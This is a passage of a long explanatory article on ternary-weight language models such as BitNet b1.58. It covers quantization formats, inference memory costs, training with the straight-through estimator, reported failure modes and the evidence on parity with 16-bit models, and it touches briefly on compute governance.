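# Ternary-weight and matrix-multiplication-free language models: scaling, inference cost and compute governance

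## What are ternary weights, and why does running a language model cost what it does?

In a ternary-weight language model, almost every stored number is -1, 0 or +1. Ordinary models use 16 bits for each number, enough for tens of thousands of distinct values. Restricting the values makes a model up to ten times smaller and turns most of its multiplications into additions and subtractions. The best-known design is BitNet b1.58, from Microsoft Research and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* that, at about 3 billion stored numbers or more, it matches a 16-bit model of the same size and training data. If that holds at the sizes people use, capable models need much less hardware to run. That matters to whoever pays for the hardware and to governments that regulate AI by controlling hardware.

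### One layer, worked by hand

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. The weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every user and prompt.

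Most weights are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix of weights, so each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. In Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 5,120 entries, so a single square matrix holds about 26 million weights.

Take a much smaller layer, with three activations (4, -2, 7) and two outputs. At full precision, which here means 16 bits, it needs six multiplications:

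- output A = 4 × 0.31 + (-2) × (-0.02) + 7 × (-0.27) = -0.61
- output B = 4 × (-0.16) + (-2) × 0.22 + 7 × 0.22 = 0.46

To make the layer ternary, divide each weight by the average size of all six, which is 0.2, and round to the nearest of -1, 0 and +1. The weights for output A become (+1, 0, -1) and those for output B become (-1, +1, +1):

- output A = 4 - 7 = -3
- output B = -4 + (-2) + 7 = 1

Multiplying both by the shared scale of 0.2 gives -0.6 and 0.2. Output A is very close to its correct value, but output B is less than half of its correct value. A network full of such errors would be useless unless its training had accounted for the rounding.

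Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling*, write the general rule as one sum minus another:

$$y_i = \sum_{j:\,W_{ij}=+1} x_j \;-\; \sum_{j:\,W_{ij}=-1} x_j$$

Inputs with a weight of zero drop out. The scale still costs a multiplication, but one per output instead of one per weight.

A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, still needs some multiplications when its weights are ternary. Its attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, multiplies activations by other activations rather than by stored weights. BitNet also keeps its embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and vectors, at high precision.

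### From 16 bits to 1.58

A computer can distinguish 2^n values with n bits. The usual 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, are floating-point formats, in which some bits hold a number's digits and others hold the position of the point. BF16 stores fewer digits than FP16 but covers a wider range. Quantization means storing the same numbers in a format with fewer possible values.

Four bits allow only sixteen patterns. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) lists the values of the common 4-bit float as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Such a coarse grid works because each small block of weights has its own scale. The MXFP4 format adds one 8-bit scale to every 32 weights, which brings total storage to 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 adds one to every 16 weights and uses 4.5 bits per weight, according to *QATFactory* (2026).

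A ternary weight carries log2(3), or about 1.58, bits of information, hence the "b1.58" in BitNet's name (the "1-bit" in many paper titles is loose usage). Computers store whole bits, so the simplest scheme uses two bits per weight and leaves one of the four patterns unused. *Bitnet.cpp* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tighter scheme that packs three weights, which have 27 possible combinations, into five bits, or 1.67 bits per weight. Other formats in the paper's comparison use up to 2.06 bits per weight.

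### Rounding a finished model, or training a coarse one

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. It needs no further training, only a small sample of text for calibration. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) calls it the default route to efficient deployment. One widely used method, GPTQ, can compress a 175-billion-parameter model to three or four bits per weight in a few hours of GPU time.

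All the weights in a group share a scale set by the largest one, so a single outlier forces the ordinary weights to be rounded to a few widely spaced values. At 8 bits there are enough values to tolerate this, and at 4 bits clever methods can compensate well enough. Having only three values leaves little room for such methods.

The alternative is quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while it is still learning. Developers can train a full-precision model further until it adapts to the rounding, which is called conversion, or they can train with rounding from random initial weights. For ternary weights, the second method is called native ternary training, and Ma and colleagues used it to build BitNet b1.58. Both methods use the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding step. Both also keep a high-precision latent copy of every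 weight, because each training step changes a weight by far too little to show in a ternary value. This copy is needed until training ends, so the savings come from running the model rather than training it.

### Why decoding waits for memory

Running a trained model is called inference. At each step, the chip must do arithmetic, roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight per token. It must also fetch the weights, because a large model does not fit in the small, fast memory on the processor. Data-centre chips hold the weights beside the processor in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies with a very wide connection. Fetching and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long the step takes. An operation is called compute-bound when the arithmetic is slower and memory-bound when the fetching is slower.

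*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on Google's TPU v5e chip. The chip can perform 1.97 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits and read 8.2 × 10^11 bytes per second, so it can perform about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and requires two operations per token. Arithmetic is therefore the bottleneck only if the chip applies each weight it reads to at least 240 tokens.

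Prefill, the processing of the prompt, easily exceeds that threshold. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process hundreds or thousands of tokens with each matrix at once, and prefill is usually compute-bound. Decoding, the writing of the answer, produces one token at a time because each token depends on the one before it. With a single user, the chip performs only two operations per fetched weight in the time it could perform 480, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

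Serving many users together spreads each fetch of the weights over more tokens, but each conversation also needs its own memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the model saves two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. This key-value cache (KV cache) grows with the conversation. For Llama 2 13B, the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 6.7 GB, compared with 26 GB for all the weights, and 240 such conversations would need 1.6 terabytes. The chip rereads each cache in full for every new token, and conversations cannot share caches, so attention during decoding stays memory-bound however many users there are, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) also points out.

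Hardware trends have made the imbalance worse. The 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

By their figures, a stack of the newest HBM draws about 40 watts to deliver 1,638 GB per second, which comes to about 49 picojoules for each 16-bit weight. In *BitNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) put a 16-bit multiplication plus an addition at 0.5 picojoules on a 7-nanometre chip. For a single user, then, fetching a weight takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as using it. When one person is decoding, the small size of a ternary model's weights should therefore matter a good deal more than its better-known lack of multiplications in the linear layers.

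The advantage shrinks as the number of simultaneous users grows. On the TPU v5e, using 8-bit weights with 16-bit arithmetic lowers the batch size at which linear layers become compute-bound from 240 tokens to 120. The same formula gives 60 tokens for 4-bit weights and 30 for ternary weights in two-bit storage. Above 30 simultaneous requests, a ternary model's linear layers would be compute-bound on that chip, and shrinking the weights further would not speed them up.

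### A 70-billion-parameter model, and its real competitor

Seventy billion weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, 35 GB at 4 bits, and about 14 GB at 1.58 bits. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of HBM and reads about 3.3 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that one pass through its full memory takes 24 milliseconds, which caps decoding for a single user at about 42 tokens per second. The table applies the same bandwidth to the 70-billion-parameter model.

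| Weight format | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Time to read them once |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 140 GB | 42 ms |
| MXFP4, with scales | 4.25 | 37 GB | 11 ms |
| 4-bit, without scales | 4 | 35 GB | 11 ms |
| Ternary, two-bit storage | 2 | 17.5 GB | 5.3 ms |
| Ternary, five bits for three weights | 1.67 | 14.6 GB | 4.4 ms |
| Ternary, theoretical limit | 1.58 | 14 GB | 4.2 ms |

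These figures are idealised because they treat every weight as compressible, although the embeddings usually stay at higher precision, and because they leave out the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that Llama 3 70B needs 1.3 GB of 16-bit cache for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000. With the larger cache included, the totals are 183 GB at 16 bits, 78 GB at 4 bits and 57 GB at 1.58 bits. The ternary model's weights are 2.5 times smaller than the 4-bit model's, but its total memory use on the longer text is only about 1.4 times smaller.

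In practice, the comparison with 4-bit weights matters most. Ma and colleagues compared BitNet b1.58 with 16-bit models, but operators have better options than 16 bits if they care about cost. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights already in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, run on a single 80 GB GPU. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many blocks of weights ("experts") and use only a few for each token. The experts hold over 90% of the parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the same format for its experts, also with quantization-aware training after the main training run.

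The loss of quality can be small. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its NVFP4 releases are 0.6 percentage points less accurate than BF16 for a model with 375 billion parameters, and 1.1 points less accurate for one with 32 billion. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply 4-bit floats directly when both weights and activations are in that format, so the 4-bit model does arithmetic faster and uses less memory.

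*The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports more than 35,000 experiments on whether a fixed total number of bits is better used for many coarse weights or fewer precise ones. Four bits per weight was almost always best. But the experiments tested only models rounded after training, and to no fewer than 3 bits, so they do not rule out a model that is ternary from the start. To improve on 4 bits, such a model would still have to roughly match a 4-bit model in half the memory, or beat it in the same memory with twice as many weights.

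### Scaling laws and the training budget

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, from quantities such as its size and training data. The simplest version, which Wang and colleagues use in *BitNet*, depends on the number of parameters N alone:

$$L(N) = aN^b + c$$

Here b is negative, so the loss falls as the model grows, and c is the part of the loss that no increase in size removes. Researchers fit the three constants on small models and extrapolate to large ones. This takes much less compute than training the large models, but it is only as reliable as the assumption that the same relationship holds at larger sizes.

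Developers do change how long they train models. One measure of this is tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens divided by the number of weights. It was about 29 for Llama 2 70B (2 trillion tokens) and about 214 for Llama 3 70B (15 trillion). The main BitNet b1.58 comparison, at 3 billion parameters, used 100 billion tokens, or about 33 per parameter. A ternary model that matches a full-precision one at 33 tokens per parameter may not match it at 200.

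The usual estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each weight is used in about two operations to compute the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. For Llama 3 70B, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The estimate doesn't depend on the number of bits per weight, so it is the same for a ternary model and a 16-bit model of the same size trained on the same data.

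Compute governance uses access to chips, or counts of operations, to regulate who builds or runs AI systems. Its main tools are export controls on advanced chips and laws that place duties on developers who use more than a certain number of operations in training.

### Before BitNet

Researchers first developed very coarse weights for image recognition. In *Ternary weight networks*, Li, Zhang and Liu (2016) found that networks with weights of -1, 0 and +1 did only slightly worse than full-precision networks on standard image benchmarks, and better than networks with only two weight values. *Loss-aware Weight Quantization of Deep Networks* (2018) reviews variations that others tried. TernaryConnect rounded weights at random, so that a weight of 0.3 became 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Trained ternary quantization used separate scales for positive and negative weights.

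Researchers later applied binary and ternary weights to language, starting with small models. They made binary and ternary versions of BERT, which analyses text but does not write it, and binary models for machine translation. In 2023, BitNet introduced binary-weight versions, trained from scratch, of the kind of model behind modern chatbots, which generates text token by token. BitNet b1.58 added zero as a third possible weight value in February 2024. Ma and colleagues argued that this makes the model more expressive, because a weight of zero lets a layer ignore an input.

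## How is a network trained when its weights can take only three values?

After each batch of text, the program training a neural network works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A ternary weight cannot change by a small amount, because it can only keep its current value or jump to one of the other two.

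BitNet avoids the problem by accumulating the small corrections in the high-precision latent weights. Wang and colleagues round these weights at every training step, and the network computes only with the rounded values.

### A forward pass through BitLinear

The rounding happens in a component named BitLinear, which replaces the linear layers inside each Transformer block. It receives a vector of activations x and holds a matrix of latent weights W. It first normalises x, dividing the activations by their root mean square so that their typical size is 1. Then it rounds them to 8-bit integers, using the largest activation to set the scale (hence "absmax"):

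$$\tilde{x} = \text{RoundClip}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\gamma},\,-128,\,127\right), \qquad \gamma = \max_j |x_j|$$

RoundClip rounds to the nearest integer and cuts off anything outside the stated range. The weights go through the same function, but their scale is the average absolute value of the whole matrix ("absmean"):

$$\tilde{W} = \text{RoundClip}\left(\frac{W}{\beta},\,-1,\,1\right), \qquad \beta = \text{mean}\,|W_{ij}|$$

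Finally the layer adds and subtracts the integers and multiplies the result by both scales, which returns it to the original units:

$$y = \frac{\beta\gamma}{127}\,\tilde{W}\tilde{x}$$

(The published formulas also add a tiny constant to each denominator.)

A layer with one output might have the latent weights 0.9, -0.2, 0.4 and -1.1. Their mean absolute value is 0.65. Dividing each weight by 0.65 gives 1.38, -0.31, 0.62 and -1.69, which round and clip to 1, 0, 1 and -1. A weight becomes zero when its absolute value is less than half the mean absolute value, here 0.325.

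Suppose the normalised activations are 1.2, -0.8, 0.5 and -1.3. The largest magnitude is 1.3, so the 8-bit integers are 117, -78, 49 and -127. The ternary sum is 117 + 49 + 127 = 293, and multiplying by 0.65 × 1.3 / 127 gives an output of 1.95. The latent weights would have given 2.87, but the gap doesn't matter in itself because the rest of the network never uses that value. Training only has to find latent weights whose rounded versions work well.

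The normalisation keeps signals at a steady size as they pass through dozens of layers. With standard starting weights, the variance of a layer's output is about equal to the mean square of its input, so fixing that mean square at 1 keeps the output variance near 1. In Wang and colleagues' tests on models with binary weights, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 20.3 with normalisation inside BitLinear and 22.1 with the placement usual in GPT-style models. Replacing absmax with a learned scale for the activations raised it further, to 24.1. The learned-scale model also trained at an eighth of the learning rate, so the change of scale may not account for the whole difference. Wang and colleagues count the higher rate as one of absmax's advantages, because absmax made training more stable.

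### A gradient for a staircase

To find the gradient for a weight, the training program multiplies together the slopes of all the operations between that weight and the loss. One of these operations is rounding, which has a slope of zero except at the points where the rounded value jumps, and its slope is undefined there. A zero slope makes the whole product zero, so with the true gradient no latent weight would ever move.

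Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, credit the standard way out to Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013). This is the straight-through estimator (STE). The network rounds on the way forward, and on the way back the training program pretends that it didn't:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \;\approx\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{W}}, \qquad \hat{W} = \beta\tilde{W}$$

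BitNet's code does this by adding to each latent weight the difference between the rounded weight and the latent one, and marking that difference as a constant. The sum equals the rounded weight, but its slope with respect to the latent weight is 1. The survey's version of the STE also sets the gradient to zero for any latent weight outside the clipping range. In the example, this would freeze 0.9 and -1.1, which lie outside ±0.65. BitNet's published code has no such condition.

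To train the example, we set the correct output to 1.85 and the loss to a tenth of the output's distance from it. The gradient at the output is then 0.1 when the output is too high and -0.1 when it is too low. The STE gradient for a weight is the output's gradient times the weight's input. For the third weight, whose input is 0.5, that is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 when the output is too high. We use a learning rate of 1, which is far too high for real training but keeps the numbers readable, and change only the third weight.

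- The latent weight moves from 0.40 to 0.35. The mean falls to 0.6375, and 0.35 still rounds to 1. No ternary weight has changed, and the output slips from 1.95 to 1.91 only because the scale is a little smaller.
- The latent weight moves from 0.35 to 0.30. The mean is now 0.625, half of it is 0.3125, and the ternary weight drops to 0. The output falls to 1.56.
- The output is now too low, so the gradient changes sign and the latent weight goes back up to 0.35. The ternary weight is 1 again and the output is 1.91.

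After that, the weight alternates forever between 0.35 and 0.30, and the output between 1.91 and 1.56. In a real layer, where the mean is taken over millions of weights, a single weight hardly affects the scale, so the first step would have done almost nothing.

The example shows the bias of the STE. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of a very small change in the ternary weight, but the weight can only move by a whole unit, and over that distance the loss may stop falling and start to rise. Song and colleagues describe the same flipping in real networks, where it makes convergence unstable at very low precision. Some methods damp the flipping or freeze weights that flip too often. Others learn the rounding scale during training or replace the staircase with a smooth curve.

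Researchers only partly understand why such a crude rule works. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Daliri, Song and Yang (2024) that, as a network with 1-bit weights grows wider, its training comes to behave like a kernel method, which is mathematically well understood, and its disadvantage on new data becomes negligible. This is consistent with BitNet's claim that the gap to 16-bit models closes with size. But the proof concerns very wide networks and doesn't establish how wide a network must be in practice, and Wang and colleagues leave a fuller theory to future work.

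### High learning rates and a late fall in the loss

Adam, the optimizer used for BitNet, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step when successive gradients agree. A latent weight 0.01 away from its threshold therefore needs about 50 steps to reach it at a learning rate of 0.0002, and about 8 at 0.0012. Until some weights cross their thresholds, each step computes gradients for almost the same ternary network. Wang and colleagues note that the problem is worst at the start, when a model should improve fastest. They tried several remedies and concluded that raising the learning rate was the simplest and best.

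That calculation uses the actual learning rates for the 3-billion-parameter models, 0.0002 for the 16-bit comparison model and 0.0012 for BitNet b1.58. At 700 million parameters, the rates were 0.00025 and 0.0015, again a factor of six. In early trials, higher rates did not improve the 16-bit models and made them unstable. In a separate test, a binary-weight BitNet converged at a peak rate of 0.001, while the 16-bit Transformer did not.

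Ternary training also produces an S-shaped loss curve. Loss ordinarily drops steeply and then levels off, but here it drops, flattens, and then drops sharply again near the end. The worked example suggests this may be because noise in the gradients keeps carrying weights back and forth across their thresholds while the learning rate is high, and the network settles only when the rate comes down and fewer weights cross. The loss halfway through a run is therefore a poor guide to the final result, and a developer who judges a ternary run early will probably underrate it.

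Wang and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate by a third halfway through training, from 0.0012 to 0.0008 in the 3-billion-parameter model, made the loss drop at that point instead of at the end. The final result was also better.

At the same point they switch off weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In an ordinary network, this discourages large weights. In BitNet it acts on the latent weights, whose size indicates how firmly a ternary value is fixed. A latent weight of 0.9 has to shrink much further than one of 0.35 before its ternary value becomes zero. Wang and colleagues reason that decay, by shrinking the latent weights, makes ternary weights change too often.

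Weight decay alone does not change any ternary weight. Shrinking all four latent weights in the example by 10% also shrinks their mean by 10%, so they still round to 1, 0, 1 and -1. But decay does shrink each weight's distance to the rounding threshold. For the third weight, the distance falls from 0.075 to 0.0675, so the next update of a given size is more likely to cross the threshold. Weight decay in BitNet therefore works rather like a gradual increase in the learning rate, which is unhelpful in the half of training when the weights should be settling.

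The evidence for this recipe is limited. Wang and colleagues publish their ablation as a chart without numbers, showing four loss curves over 100 billion tokens for learning rates of 0.0010 and 0.0015 with different decay settings. They also state that removing weight decay made training loss fall faster even when the learning rate stayed the same. This evidence does not show how much each change contributes in larger models.

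### Why training stays expensive

Besides the latent weights, BitNet training keeps the gradients and the optimizer state in high precision, which takes more memory. The Adam optimizer stores two running averages for every weight. If the latent weight and the two averages take four bytes each, a 3-billion-parameter model needs 36 GB for them, excluding gradients and activations. The finished ternary weights would fit in about 0.6 GB.

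Ternary weights don't reduce the arithmetic needed for training. BitNet's training code converts the rounded numbers back to floating point and runs a standard matrix multiplication, so the rounding is extra work. Special software could in principle replace some of these multiplications with additions, but about a third of the operations in training would remain multiplications, because the gradient for each weight is the product of an activation and an output gradient, neither of which is ternary.

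### Weights stuck near zero

If latent weights follow a bell curve, BitNet's threshold sets about 31% of them to zero. Several researchers suspect that many of these weights are wasted. In *Tequila*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a problem they call "deadzone trapping". They argue that a weight inside the zero range contributes nothing to the output, so the gradient it receives through the STE is mostly noise. This noise occasionally pushes the weight over the threshold, but without a consistent gradient it soon falls back. They found latent weights piling up at the edge of the zero range, which fits this account.

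The argument slightly overstates the problem. A zeroed weight's gradient is computed like any other weight's, as the output's gradient times the input, and it correctly measures whether a small move away from zero would help. It cannot show whether a jump to 1 or -1 would help, which is the ordinary bias of the STE.

Tequila, developed largely at Tencent, gives the zeroed weights a second job. It adds them up, multiplies the total by a small constant λ, and adds the result to the layer's output:

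$$y = \beta\sum_i \tilde{w}_i x_i \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i \in D} w_i$$

Here D is the set of weights that currently round to zero. The extra term doesn't depend on the input, so developers can compute it once after training and store it as a single number per output. During training, it adds λ times the output's gradient to the gradient of every zeroed weight, without passing through any rounding. An earlier version, in which the extra term depended on the sign of each input, needed more computation at inference and helped less.

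Huang and colleagues tested the method by converting Meta's Llama 3.2 models to ternary weights, training on 10 billion tokens. The original 1-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 44.5% after plain absmean rounding and 47.1% with Tequila. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the three averages were 58.0%, 51.0% and 53.0%. Tequila recovered a little under half of the loss in the smaller model and just over a quarter in the larger one.

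The abstract claims a gap of less than 1% to full precision, which is true for the smaller model on the two ARC science benchmarks. But that model is 8.6 points behind on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, and the larger model is 4.3 and 7.6 points behind on the ARC benchmarks.

It is also unclear why Tequila works, although the gain in accuracy is better established. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so if activations are around 1 in size, the new term changes a weight's gradient on any one token by about 0.1%. The term may still matter because it is steadier than the rest of the gradient, and removing parts of the method did progressively lower accuracy on ARC-Easy.

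In the same experiments, three methods that learn their scales or thresholds during training averaged between 35% and 37% on the smaller model, far below BitNet's simpler absmean rule. Huang and colleagues think the additional parameters slow convergence. If so, training on only 10 billion tokens would especially disadvantage these methods.

Uhlmann (2025), in *The Fourth State*, proposes another way to help weights leave the zero range. He uses the spare fourth pattern of two-bit storage to distinguish a positive zero from a negative zero. Both count as 0 in the forward pass, but in the backward pass the training program multiplies the gradient of a zeroed weight by the stored sign. Uhlmann calculates that this produces up to 30 times as many informative events per pass through the data and lets weights leave the zero range much faster.

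These results are mathematical and aren't supported by a trained model. The sign of a zeroed weight is not new information during training, because the latent weight already has it. The estimate of how quickly weights escape assumes that ordinary ternary training gives zeroed weights no gradient, but BitNet's code gives them one. The factor of 30 depends on an assumed shape for the weight distribution, and is only about 4 with the Laplace distribution and the threshold that Uhlmann recommends.

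The gradient rule looks wrong when applied literally. In the worked example, the weight of -0.2 has an input of -0.8, so its gradient is -0.08 and training should push the weight up, which would lower the output as intended. Multiplying by the stored negative sign changes the gradient to +0.08 and pushes the weight down towards -1, which would raise the output. Signed-zero ternary can't be considered a remedy until somebody trains a network this way and gets good results.

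### A collapse that the loss barely shows

Loss and benchmark scores may not show all the damage that coarse weights do. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured stored facts directly. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a name, a birth date and five other attributes drawn from lists of known length. Because they knew exactly how much information the text contained, they could calculate from a model's loss how many bits it had learned per parameter. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 2.5 to 50 million parameters, from scratch on more facts than each could hold.

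Most training runs lower the learning rate gradually along a cosine curve. With that schedule, the ternary models stored a small and shrinking fraction of what 16-bit models of the same size did. The table also shows results for a schedule that holds the rate at its peak and lowers it only in the last 10% of training.

| Model size | Facts retained relative to 16-bit, cosine schedule | Perplexity relative to 16-bit, cosine schedule | Facts retained, 10% cooldown |
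|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 36% | 1.39× | not tested |
| 10 million | 24% | 1.41× | 26% |
| 25 million | 9% | 1.58× | 24% |
| 50 million | 6% | 2.88× | 25% |

The larger models had learned more than this and then lost it. To find out when, Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained healthy 25-million-parameter models at fixed learning rates. All eight runs at rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed, after 170 to 410 passes through the facts. Collapsed models did not recover when returned to a safe rate for 250 passes. A cosine schedule keeps the rate in the dangerous range for about 230 passes, compared with about 23 for the short cooldown. A brief drop in the rate is still useful because capacity rises within ten passes, but staying at the low rate does harm.

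The collapse was caused by one item in the biographies, the month of birth, which these models never learned to predict. The output-layer weights for the twelve months kept growing anyway, and the model's predictions went from random to wrong with very high confidence. The collapse disappeared when Paudel and Sheshappanavar removed the month or made it predictable from the person's first name. Training the output layer at a tenth of the usual rate also prevented the collapse in models trained from scratch.

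This makes "knowledge collapse" a rather strong name. In one collapsed model, the loss for predicting the month was 9.07, compared with 2.49 for random guessing. Spread over 1.12 million people and 27 million parameters, the excess loss amounts to about 0.39 bits per parameter, which is more than the measured fall from roughly 0.41 to 0.12. Predictions of the other attributes were almost unchanged. With a different method of estimating capacity, the short cooldown raised the estimate for the 25-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.7. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge is really lost.

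It is also unclear whether BitNet would have this problem. The models that collapsed used the clipped version of the STE, and all six of the 25-million-parameter runs that combined it with the cosine schedule ended badly. BitNet's code uses the plain version, and two runs with that version did not collapse. Two runs with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, did not collapse either. Both alternatives stored less than the clipped version did when it was trained with a short cooldown. One of three 16-bit models with 50 million parameters also crashed, so coarse weights seem to worsen an existing weakness.

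Even with the better schedule, ternary models stored about a quarter as much as 16-bit models (last column of the table). At 25 million parameters and with the short cooldown, the 4-bit model learned 1.23 bits per parameter and the ternary model 0.41. Dividing by the storage gives about 0.31 bits learned per bit of 4-bit weight and 0.26 per bit of ternary weight. The ternary figure is too high, because that model's embedding and output layers were actually 4-bit. On this test, 4-bit weights therefore made slightly better use of memory. These are tiny models trained on artificial text, and nobody has shown that the ratio holds for models a hundred times larger.

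Rounding the weights after training was much worse. Every post-training method that Paudel and Sheshappanavar tried scored zero below 4 bits. Converting a 16-bit model to ternary weights through further training did better. The model lost around 90% of its facts within 25 passes, but then improved to the same level as a ternary model trained from scratch.

### Fine-tuning that disappears on export

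The last step is to convert the latent weights into the ternary weights that users download. In *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) found that this step can undo most of a fine-tuning run. They examined the export tools for three families of ternary models: Falcon-E from the Technology Innovation Institute, BitCPM from OpenBMB, and Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B-4T. All three convert the latent weights to BF16 before making them ternary.

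BF16 values near 0.31 are about 0.002 apart. Suppose the threshold between ternary 0 and 1 is 0.3130, and a latent weight starts at 0.3125, which is a BF16 value and rounds to a ternary 0. Fine-tuning moves it to 0.3132, so its ternary value becomes 1. The export tool then rounds 0.3132 to the nearest BF16 value, 0.3125, and the ternary weight returns to 0. Fine-tuning with small updates leaves most of the weights whose ternary values it changes just past the threshold, where this rounding can undo the change.

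Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned one model from each family on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested each model on 512 questions before and after export. Strict scoring requires the answer in the format used for training, while a looser rule accepts the last number in the response.

| Model | Learning rate | Strict accuracy before export | Strict accuracy after export | Change under the looser rule |
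|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E, 1 billion | 0.000003125 | 58.8% | 0.8% | -11.7 points |
| BitCPM, 0.5 billion | 0.000003125 | 36.1% | 0.4% | -23.1 points |
| BitNet b1.58 2B-4T | 0.0001 | 58.4% | 30.9% | +7.6 points |
| Falcon-E, 1 billion | 0.0005 | 15.8% | 16.2% | +0.2 points |

At the low rate, the conversion to BF16 reversed about 96% of the weights that Falcon-E's fine-tuning had switched from zero to 1 or -1. Much of the damage was to the answer format, so the looser score fell far less, and for BitNet it rose. The drop in the strict score recurred with three new random seeds in each model. Sahai and colleagues chose the low rates to study the effect and don't present them as normal practice. At Falcon-E's documented rate, shown in the last row, export made no detectable difference, and the same was true after a longer training run.

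Published models show signs of the same problem. Depending on the model, between 0.8% and 1.8% of the released ternary weights differ from the values obtained by rounding the released latent weights in 32-bit arithmetic. Compared with those 32-bit values, the released ternary weights gave a higher loss for both Falcon-E base models, a lower loss for BitNet 2B-4T, and no detectable difference for the two Falcon-E chat models.

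Developers can easily fix this by exporting the ternary weights used in training directly, without first converting to BF16. Exported models then scored within the four-point margin that Sahai and colleagues had set. Keeping the latent weights in BF16 during fine-tuning causes the same rounding at every step. In one such run on BitNet 2B-4T, every ternary weight ended at its starting value. Strict accuracy still rose by 56 points, so the improvement must have come from elsewhere in the model. Most of it probably came from learning the answer format, because the looser score rose by only 5 points, which was within the margin of error. With simulated stochastic rounding of the latent weights, ternary weights changed again, and accuracy stayed within four points of that from training in 32-bit precision.

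## Do ternary Transformers match 16-bit ones of the same size and training data?

Whether a ternary model matches a 16-bit one depends on what is held equal. With the same number of parameters and the same training text, the two cost about the same to train, and the ternary model needs much less memory. Someone with a fixed amount of memory would compare the ternary model with a 16-bit or 4-bit model that has fewer parameters and uses the same memory. Someone with a fixed training budget wants the best model that budget can produce, whatever its format. BitNet's main claim is about models with equal parameters and training text, and most experiments test only that comparison.

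### Binary weights, up to 30 billion parameters

The largest models in this literature have binary weights, limited to -1 and +1. Wang and colleagues trained binary models at eight sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and 16-bit Transformers on the same data. They fitted their scaling law to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and it accurately predicted the loss of the 13-billion and 30-billion models. They report that the gap in loss between binary and 16-bit models shrank from 0.5 to 0.09 as size increased. A gap of 0.09 means the binary model's perplexity is about 9% higher.

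The paper's discussion section gives 0.09 as the gap at 100 billion parameters and concludes that binary models with trillions of parameters might lose nothing. But the largest model in the paper's list of configurations has 30 billion parameters, and the paper reports no measurement at 100 billion. The 0.09 is therefore either the gap at 30 billion or an extrapolation of the fitted curves.

A bigger problem is that the large models trained on little text for their size. Every model saw about 10.5 billion tokens (40,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long). That is 84 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 1.6 for the 6.7-billion model and 0.35 for the largest. A 30-billion-parameter model of either kind trained on so little text is probably limited by its data and not by how much its weights can store, so coarse weights would do little harm. This experiment can't show whether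 the gap narrowed because the models were larger, because they trained less for their size, or both.

At 6.7 billion parameters, the binary model had a perplexity of 17.07 and averaged 55.9% on four tasks, compared with 15.19 and 57.8% for the 16-bit model. Rounding the 16-bit model to 4 bits with GPTQ gave a perplexity of 16.05, better than the binary model's, but a worse task average of 52.9%. So a model with better perplexity can have lower task accuracy.

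### Ternary weights, up to 3 billion parameters

The evidence for parity at 3 billion parameters comes from BitNet b1.58. The team trained ternary models and its own 16-bit reproductions of Llama, with the same layer sizes, on 100 billion tokens of the open RedPajama dataset. Perplexity is averaged over two standard test sets and accuracy over seven tasks.

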